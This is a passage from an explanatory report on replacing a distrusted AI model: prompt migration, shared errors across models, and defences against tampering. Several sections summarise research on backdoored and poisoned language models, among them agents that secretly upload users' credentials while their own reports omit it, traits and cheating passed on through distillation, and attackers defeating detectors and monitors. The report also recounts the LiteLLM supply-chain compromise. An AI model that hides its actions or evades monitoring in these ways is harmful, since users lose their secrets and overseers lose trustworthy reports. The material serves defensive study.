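0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) = 71%,

and the chance that a rejected one is correct is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.625) = 13%. Casey and colleagues averaged these chances over all the answers for each model, and repeated the calculation with other plausible error rates to get a range. Starting from even odds is pessimistic, since the human judges had found 40 of 54 answers correct. The method therefore probably understates both the models' accuracy and the differences between them.

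By this measure, the main replacement, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, answered correctly more often than Claude 3 Haiku, by 9.8 percentage points on Verint's questions (90% interval, 4.2 to 16.2) and 6.4 points on a public set. Its share of "I don't know" answers on Verint's questions fell from 11.7% to 3.2%.

However, the published results don't include a count of regressions, the questions that Claude 3 Haiku answered correctly and Qwen3-32B did not. There could be many of them despite the 9.8-point gain. Verint had both models' answers to the same questions, so it could have listed the regressions with little extra work.

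Verint's prompt needed much less work than Tursio's. The team tried manual changes, Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser and DSPy on its second replacement model, and none was clearly better than the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. DSPy's prompts improved accuracy on Verint's questions but not on the public set. Part of that improvement came from the model answering "I don't know" more often. One likely reason for the difference between the companies is that Verint's prompt already specified the format and instructed the model to use only the sources, whereas Tursio's relied on the old model's guesses.

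### Translating prompts automatically

PromptBridge tries to reduce the work of rewriting prompts by learning how two models' best prompts differ. It works in three stages:

1. For a set of practice tasks, software searches for the best prompt for each model. It repeatedly runs a prompt, scores the answers and asks a language model to propose an improvement.
2. GPT-5 compares the two models' best prompts for each task and writes a summary of the differences.
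3. GPT-5 uses this summary to rewrite an old prompt for a task it has not seen before.

Wang and colleagues tested it on programming tasks, with GPT-4o as the old model. The figures are the percentage of tasks that the new model solved on the first attempt.

| New model | Simple tasks, old prompt | Simple tasks, translated | Contest tasks, old prompt | Contest tasks, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
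| o3 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| o4-mini | 96.5 | 98.4 | 40.1 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7 | 79.9 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

These are large improvements, but some of the gain may come from ordinary prompt improvement, since Wang and colleagues say the old prompt can also be viewed as a default one. The method was less reliable in a system of four cooperating agents. When only the planning agent changed to Llama, the system solved 92.1% of tasks with the old prompt and 87.2% with the translated one. The other three agents were still set up for the kind of plan GPT-4o wrote, which may be why a prompt better suited to Llama made the whole system worse.

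In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) separate a prompt into the meaning of the task, the structure of the output and the conventions of the provider. They studied prompts that extract details such as colour and screen size from product listings. The description of the task worked well on other models, so they kept it unchanged and used software to search for better versions of the other two parts.

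This reduced the human work from about 60 person-days per model to two, and the results were about as good as those of expert prompt writers. The office could similarly keep its definition of an urgent letter separate from its layout instructions. Then it would have to revise only the layout instructions for most new models.

Translation can also raise the running cost. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the translated prompt raised the cost per request from about 5 cents to 16. The F1 score, which combines how many details the model finds with how many of its answers are right, rose from 76.9% to 77.5%. An office with a million letters a year would pay about $110,000 more for a barely noticeable improvement.

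### One agent with four models

In *Speak for Me*, Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026) tried four models in an agent that attends a meeting on behalf of an absent person. Separate modules track the discussion, decide whether to speak, choose a point and phrase it. This design stayed the same for all four models.

The agent worked with all four models, and its F1 score for choosing when to speak ranged from 57.9 to 69.2. But its behaviour varied with the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made more of the absent person's points but also strayed off topic more. With Qwen3.6-27B, it rarely strayed but missed 17.8% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 2.5% with GPT-4o in the main experiment. Khan and colleagues suggest adjusting the agent's numerical thresholds for speaking to suit each new model.

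The modular design helped here because the thresholds were visible and easy to change. But it did not make the models interchangeable. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen without adjusting anything would have made the delegate noticeably quieter in the meeting.

### Whether better models make migration easy

One could reasonably object that only weak models have these problems, and that a sufficiently capable model will understand any clear prompt. Some evidence supports this. In the Amazon study, stronger models lost less performance when they used another model's prompt. Verint's old prompt worked well on newer models. When Yu and colleagues moved from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of cases regressed with the simple grading prompt.

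But a system can break because its new model follows instructions better. Tursio's prompts failed on GPT-4.1 partly because that model followed them more literally and filled in fewer gaps. Even a more capable model also cannot infer from a vague prompt whether the office has come to rely on summaries that leave out past deadlines.

Capability doesn't guarantee a consistent format either. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 when Xu and Wu required exact compliance. The gap almost disappeared when they ignored small differences in format. Sol was therefore about as good at the underlying tasks, but a program that needed the exact format would have failed more often with Sol.

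A stronger version of the objection is that capable models can do the migration themselves. They can already rewrite prompts, as the Amazon results show, and they will probably get much better at it. This could make the change easy, but the software still needs scored examples to test whether a rewritten prompt is better. If the office has none, an AI system could help write them, but somebody who knows the work has to decide which answers are right.

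### What to keep ready

An operator that may have to replace a model quickly needs to have a set of tests ready in advance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic format checks and "canary" cases that reveal changes in the model's characteristic behaviour. It also advises customers to pin the model version where the provider allows it, and to run the tests after every update.

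Besides a random sample of letters, the collection should include rare letters that could do serious harm and every failure that staff have reported. If one letter in 200 is an eviction notice, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. Running 300 letters ten times on each of two models takes 6,000 requests. At one cent per request, that costs $60, so the staff's time will be the main expense.

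The reference answers need rules as well as examples. Verint's three judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct if it left out one item from a list, and one of them misread a question about state benefits. They had to agree on guidelines before they could mark consistently. The office would likewise need to decide whether a summary must mention a deadline that has passed.

The office should also save the old model's answers while that model is still running, because without them it can't compare the old and new models later. These answers show what the rest of the system has been receiving. They should not automatically become the reference answers, especially if the office is replacing the old model out of distrust.

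Finally, the office needs a substitute that it has already used. It could keep a second model with its own prompt, thresholds and software settings, send it a small share of real letters every week, and have it handle all the letters for one day twice a year. An older model is a risky choice, even if it is cheap. Yu and colleagues found that upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of cases, while going back broke 21.8%. Tursio needed a couple of weeks for a migration even with its tests in place, so an office that might have to switch overnight needs to do most of that work in advance.

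## When the replacement has the same fault

An office that replaces a model that overlooks deadlines in tables may find that the new one overlooks them too. Engineers call this a common-mode fault, meaning one that supposedly independent components share, so they fail on the same cases. Engineers were debating how often this happens long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

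In the 1970s some engineers began to promote N-version programming to make software more reliable. Several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million.

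Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986, tested whether separately written programs really do fail independently. The experiment had four stages:

1. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each got the same specification for a small anti-missile program. It had to check 15 geometric conditions on simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the work with each other.
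2. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere.
3. The 27 finished programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, ran on one million further random cases.
4. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers. A version failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong.

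Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

The common faults also appeared at both universities, so shared teachers can't explain them. In one case, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes in the same places.

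Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students' work was casual, the task too small and the testing too light. They said a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to a UCLA study of six programs that had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. The UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ.

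This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but it reports that a NASA-led group, which analysed 20 programs written by a process much like UCLA's, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. One of the critics belonged to that group, which makes its result hard to dismiss. A stricter process might still reduce the number of common faults, though nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment.

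### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose the complaints office has two models that each fail on 5% of letters. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of letters. If the second model fails on 60% of the letters where the first does, both fail on 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. That is 12 times as many, although each model is 95% accurate in both cases.

If an office replaces the first model with the second, 30 of the 50 faulty letters stay faulty. The other 20 are fixed, but 20 letters that were correct become faulty.

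Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example, ρ is about 0.58. The formula also shows that an operator can reduce the overlap in two ways, by choosing a model whose errors are less correlated with the old one's or by choosing one that makes fewer errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. With those values and an old model that fails 5% of the time, the results are:

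| New model's error rate | Correlation with old model's errors | Letters on which both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.26 | 1.5% |
| 2% | 0.36 | 1.2% |

A more accurate model from the same family can leave fewer of the old faults than a model from another family that is as weak as the original. Changing families made little difference in measurements of 15 freely downloadable models. Pairs from the same family accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Both methods used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary use.

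### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option. This leaves out questions both got right, on which any two good models agree.

On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would produce 33% agreement. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, average agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

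Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of these pairs went with more agreement. On Hugging Face, having the same developer went with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, having the same developer went with only 2.2 points more, and accuracy mattered more. They estimated that when two Helm models are both wrong, they agree about 13.5 points more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both are average. A customer who switches from one leading company to another therefore avoids the small same-developer effect but not the larger effect of accuracy.

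If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error, which would affect the figures for accurate models most. Agreement also measures only how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the overlap directly by giving mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key. But switching between these providers would not have helped with any of them. In a smaller test on mixed subjects, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families.

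In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million further cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

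Better models may not always overlap more. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that the stronger models among the 12 they tested failed in more distinctive ways, at least compared with other companies' models. They looked at which tests a program fails, whereas Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong option a model picks, so the findings could both be right.

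Shared errors also weaken the testing of a substitute if another language model judges its answers, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the substitute will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Adding more judges helps less when they share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models together provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Verint avoided some of this danger by first comparing its automatic judges with people.

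### Shared training data

The mistakes discussed so far are ordinary ones that models may share because the task is hard. Models can also share a fault that spread from a common origin, which matters more when the operator suspects tampering.

One such origin is the text that models learn from. Suppliers collect much of it from the public internet, so the same documents can end up in several companies' training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, studied how many harmful documents an attacker must plant to give a model a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

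The number of documents the attacker needed hardly changed with the size of the dataset. If the attacker had needed a fixed share of the data, the largest dataset would have required 43 times as many documents as the smallest. A supplier therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute an attack.

A single set of planted documents could affect models from several suppliers at once, including the replacement. The experiments don't show that this has happened. The researchers trained their own models, which were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a supplier's filtering or later training may remove some of the effect. But an operator that suspects a public source poisoned its old model can't assume that a rival supplier left that source out of its training data.

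The operator's own data can also spread a fault. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. If somebody had planted letters in the office's collection, and the office fine-tuned both its old and new models on it, both could end up with the same backdoor, even if they came from different companies.

### One model under two names

A company can sell another company's model under its own brand with little or no adjustment. A customer that switches from one brand to the other still gets the same base model, along with any faults the adjustment did not remove.

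Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these, differing on only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one based on a close relative of the other, agreed less often, on 97%.

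This is strong evidence of some connection, but it does not show what the connection is. One model could be a version of the other, or somebody could have mixed up the leaderboard's data. It is also a single case, so we can't use it to estimate how common hidden relationships are. Still, it suggests a way to test a proposed substitute. An operator can give the substitute and the old model a large set of difficult questions, and if they make almost exactly the same mistakes, the operator should ask the supplier why.

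### Learning from another model's answers

Companies often train a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. This is called distillation. The student can pick up faults visible in that output. If the teacher's summaries leave out deadlines in tables, the student will learn to leave them out too.

A student model can also pick up traits that are not visible in the examples, which is known as subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed, as with GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

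Dubiński and colleagues showed that traits more serious than a fondness for owls can spread in the same way between models with a common base. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They trained its student only on numbers, yet the student answered in French 23.5% of the time for prompts with one of those names, and never for prompts with a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess task. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

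In several of these experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the finished text. A rival company would usually have only the text. The students also showed the traits more weakly than their teachers did, but filtering the data for suspicious words did not prevent the transfer.

Later studies suggest that a common base is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied how closely small teacher and student models were related. When both were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

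*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. After training on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model, another copy of Qwen named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent. The paper also cites earlier work in which traits passed between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, which is important because real distillation mostly uses prose.

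The effect may be too fragile to matter much in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when those instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13% without them, close to the 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained a whole model, but that model was very small.

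On this evidence, a student with the same base as a compromised teacher is a poor substitute. A student from another family is much safer but not certain to be clean. If the office suspects tampering, it should also avoid fine-tuning the new model on the old model's saved answers.

### When imperfect diversity is enough

A second model can be useful even if it doesn't fail independently of the first. Knight and Leveson's programs failed about 700 times in a million on average, while voting groups of three failed about 40 times. Groups of independent programs would have failed about once, so most of the theoretical benefit was lost, but voting was still 17 times more reliable than using a single program. With the AI-written programs, voting in threes reduced the average from 387 failures to 131.

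The benefit of voting depends on how different the models are. Nogueira and colleagues had groups of five programs vote on each answer. When the programs came from different models, voting achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% when they all came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

Choosing models by how they behave instead of by brand also helps. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used compression to compare the answers 38 models gave to 100 open-ended prompts. If two texts take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share a lot of structure. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in a majority vote than equally capable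 groups. The gain is modest, but operators can measure this diversity without reference answers.

Diversity is most useful when the system can do something safe if two components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs gave different results. The office could have staff read every letter on which its two models disagree. With the 60% overlap in the earlier example, they would read 40 letters in every 1,000 and correct 20 of the new model's 50 errors. The other 30 would go unnoticed because both models made the same mistake. If the models' errors were independent, staff would read 95 letters and miss only two or three errors.

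Overlap tends to be worst on difficult cases. When Nogueira and colleagues looked only at extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, the share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance rose from 66% to 72%. A second model is therefore least likely to help with unusual letters, where the office may need it most.

Different models can also make the same mistake because their instructions are unclear. Some of the AI-written programs disagreed with the reference because the specification didn't make clear how to measure an angle. If the office's prompt doesn't say whether a deadline in an attachment counts, several models may get it wrong in the same way. The office should check for unclear instructions first, because rewriting a sentence is much easier than changing supplier.

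### What to ask about a substitute

An operator that is worried about errors or tampering, and not only about its supplier's terms, should find out where the substitute came from:

1. Which base model is it built on, in which version? If it has the same base as the distrusted model, the supplier needs to explain why the fault would not be there too.
2. When did the collection of its training data end, and does the data include the suspected source? A supplier may refuse to list all its data but still be willing to answer a question about one website or dataset.
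3. Did the supplier train it on other models' answers, and if so, which models and when? The old model's answers from before the tampering are less worrying than later ones.
4. Who has fine-tuned it since, and on what? This includes the operator's own staff and contractors.
5. Which prompts, documents and filters will stay in place after the change? A fault in any of them will survive it.

Suppliers may not know all the answers, especially if they bought the base model from someone else. The office can still test for ordinary errors by giving the substitute the letters that the old model got wrong. Suppose the office has 50 of these letters and the substitute normally fails on 5% of letters. If the two models' errors were independent, the substitute would fail on two or three of the 50. If it fails on 30, the true overlap is probably between 46% and 72%, and the office should look for another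 model or have staff read that kind of letter.

If the office has no reference answers, it can use a check proposed by Gorbett and colleagues. The office asks both models whether a letter contains a deadline and, separately, whether it contains none. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. In tests on true and false statements, this kind of check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It misses a deadline if both models consistently answer that there is none.

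Neither test would reliably reveal a backdoor. If the office suspects tampering and can't get answers about a substitute's origins, the safest choice may be an older model from another family, with a documented base and training data collected before the tampering began. That model will probably make more ordinary mistakes, so staff would need to check more of its work.

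## Removing a compromised model and what it left behind

An operator looks for a clean substitute only after it suspects tampering, and a well-made backdoor gives it little reason to. Even after someone finds the tampering, replacing the model may not be enough, because the attacker may already have stolen access keys or left instructions in files that the next model will read.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

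In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two small, freely downloadable models as compromised agents. Each agent did software tasks normally until the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. From then on it also sent the user's credentials (passwords and access keys) to an outside address in at least 99.6% of requests. In the main tests, none of its replies mentioned this. The larger agent's average score across 18 standard benchmarks was within a point of the original model's, so a buyer who compared scores would have had no warning.

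An agent's report of its work is therefore poor evidence of what it did. The training caused the model not to mention the upload. When the researchers showed the original model the same action in its own history, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020. The teams mainly used two methods to find backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was more successful but needs a lot of computing. Reese and colleagues consider finding backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem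 because there are too many possible inputs to search.

They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. An operator may not need to know whether somebody planted the fault in order to replace the model. It does need to know before the clean-up, because a planted fault, unlike an accidental one, could have been designed to steal passwords.

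### What newer detectors can do

Many detectors require the user to know what behaviour to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds that this is true of all the methods it discusses, and that most of them also need labelled examples of the behaviour.

The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on three signs of a backdoor. The model's attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, the model tends to reveal fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, and it often responds to an approximate version of the trigger. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then extracts suspicious phrases and ranks them. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same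 response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other types of backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that finds triggers without running the suspect model, by comparing its weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

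*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes giving a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones. A detector like this is much better at confirming a suspicion than at screening every model, because the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common backdoors are. If one fine-tuned model in 1,000 has a backdoor, then among 100,000 models the detector would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,200 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. If the operator already thinks there is an even chance that a model has a backdoor, an alarm raises that chance to about 97%, while a clean result lowers it to 13%.

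All three methods need the model's files, so the complaints office couldn't use them on a model that runs on its supplier's machines. Testing a model without its files is harder. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, which revealed a trigger in about 2% of attempts.

An operator can also check what an agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects each tool call (an agent's request to run a command) before it runs. A small classifier screens every call, and a language model reads the conversation to judge the most suspicious ones. The monitor stopped every attempt to send out the credentials, but all the malicious calls contained the same command, so it is unclear how well it would handle others. It also wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, or about 17 false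 alarms a day for an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls daily.

A monitor of this kind wouldn't help with a model that rates complaints about one company as low urgency, because "low" is a normal answer. The office could instead run a second model on the same letters and sort the disagreements by company. This would work only if the second model did not have the same backdoor.

### When clean data brings out a backdoor

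A supplier could try to catch tampering earlier by testing its training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a set of examples may seem harmless when tested alone and still plant a backdoor when mixed with clean data. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They told a small Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German.
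2. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. It never answered in German.
3. They fine-tuned another copy on the same 5,000 lists together with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users. It answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

This is probably because the name and the number task always occur together in the 5,000 lists. Training could link German to either, but it tends to link it to the task, which makes up most of the text. The link then has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean lists show the same task without any connection to German, so training links German to the name instead.

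Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula. The share of the hidden trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and the result stays at 3%.

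The formula fits the overall pattern, but Clarke and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. It doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

The effect is not limited to German. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading under an instruction that only the grade mattered. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed at about the level of the untrained model.

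The experiments used small models and deliberately constructed data, so nobody knows how often this happens in commercial training. But a supplier that tests each batch of data separately could approve a harmful one. The office could create such a mixture by accident if it fine-tuned its new model on both the old model's summaries and summaries written by staff. Adding more clean summaries might make the problem worse, so the office should remove the suspect ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that show which source an example came from, but they have not tested this.

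### Which model is answering

After replacing a suspect model, the office needs to confirm that the new one is producing the answers. If the office runs the model itself, it can calculate the model file's checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) and compare it with the published one. If the office uses a supplier or gateway, it normally receives only text, so it has no file to check.

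Substitution happens, at least in the less reputable part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model connections from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed an identity test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also found silent substitutions among ten commercial gateways.

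Asking a model for its name does little to identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that one line in the system prompt could often make a model claim to be a different one. When they asked for technical details such as size, the answers were correct less than 5% of the time. Software trained to recognise models by their writing style could not distinguish a model from a compressed copy of it.

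Statistical tests do better. The method that Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *API-TAIL* has four steps:

1. The customer sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. It runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The score is z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.
3. It adjusts for the provider's settings by finding the temperature at which the scores average out to about zero. An honest provider may use an unusual setting, but this shifts all the answers together.
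4. It counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce, it flags the provider.

The threshold in the experiments was between five and eight out-of-place answers. If a provider secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model, and enough of them must look out of place to exceed the threshold. The test detected this substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It was weakest against the previous version of the advertised model. In one set-up, the test detected that version no more than 7% of the time, even when the older version answered a quarter of the requests.

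Among 26 honest providers, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. If the office tested that provider every month and the errors were independent, it would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The office should therefore repeat a positive test before accusing anyone. Each test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing.

This test requires a copy of the advertised model, so customers can't use it for Claude or ChatGPT. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that instead asks the model for random numbers or strings. Models' answers deviate from true randomness in characteristic ways, so the customer can compare them with answers from a connection it trusts. When a substitute handled 30% of requests, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. These figures cover only pairs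 of models that were different enough to begin with. The test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, because of compression or differences in their computing software. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that somebody has substituted another model.

Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider may recognise common test questions and use the real model only to answer those. They see more promise in trusted hardware, in which a protected part of the processor can prove which model it is running, though the provider would have to install it. This would confirm only the model's identity, and the right model could still contain a backdoor.

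### The compromise of LiteLLM

Attackers can also target the software between the office and its models. On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched a machine for cloud keys, database passwords, login keys and anything in its environment variables, where programs often keep the keys to their AI models. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's but wasn't the company's. The next day, Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned a security mailing list that the code also installed a backdoor. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the code could spread through clusters of connected servers.

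LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool it used to scan its software for security problems. They apparently used stolen credentials to bypass the normal release process. The source code on GitHub was unaffected, so anyone who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and PyPI's block at 13:38, about three hours later. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check, and a careful operator should use that longer period.

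Customers who ran LiteLLM's official image did not get the malicious code because the image specified the exact version of every package. Others got a malicious version because they had requested the newest one or because another program had installed LiteLLM for them. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that a review of the last 20 versions found no signs of compromise. The company released a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt release system, and it now signs its images so that customers can check their origin.

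A gateway makes an attack like this worse. If the office uses four suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them, and the gateway holds all four keys, one bad update exposes all four keys. Replacing one model with another doesn't undo the exposure.

The office can reduce this risk at moderate cost. It should install only the exact versions it has approved, and wait a few days before adopting a new one unless it fixes an urgent security problem. The malicious LiteLLM packages were removed within six hours, so even a short wait would have avoided them. The gateway should run on a machine that stores no other passwords, and its keys should have spending limits. If that machine can connect only to the four suppliers' addresses, stolen keys are much harder to send elsewhere. The office also needs one direct connection to a supplier, with a key the gateway never held, so it can keep working with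 the gateway switched off.

### Cleaning up in order

Suppose the office used an agent that summarised letters, wrote small programs and kept notes for later. In June the office learns that somebody had tampered with the agent's model by April. The order of the clean-up matters because some steps are useless or harmful if taken too early.

1. It disconnects the agent and the gateway but keeps copies of their logs, files and notes. Deleting everything at once would destroy the evidence of what the attacker did.
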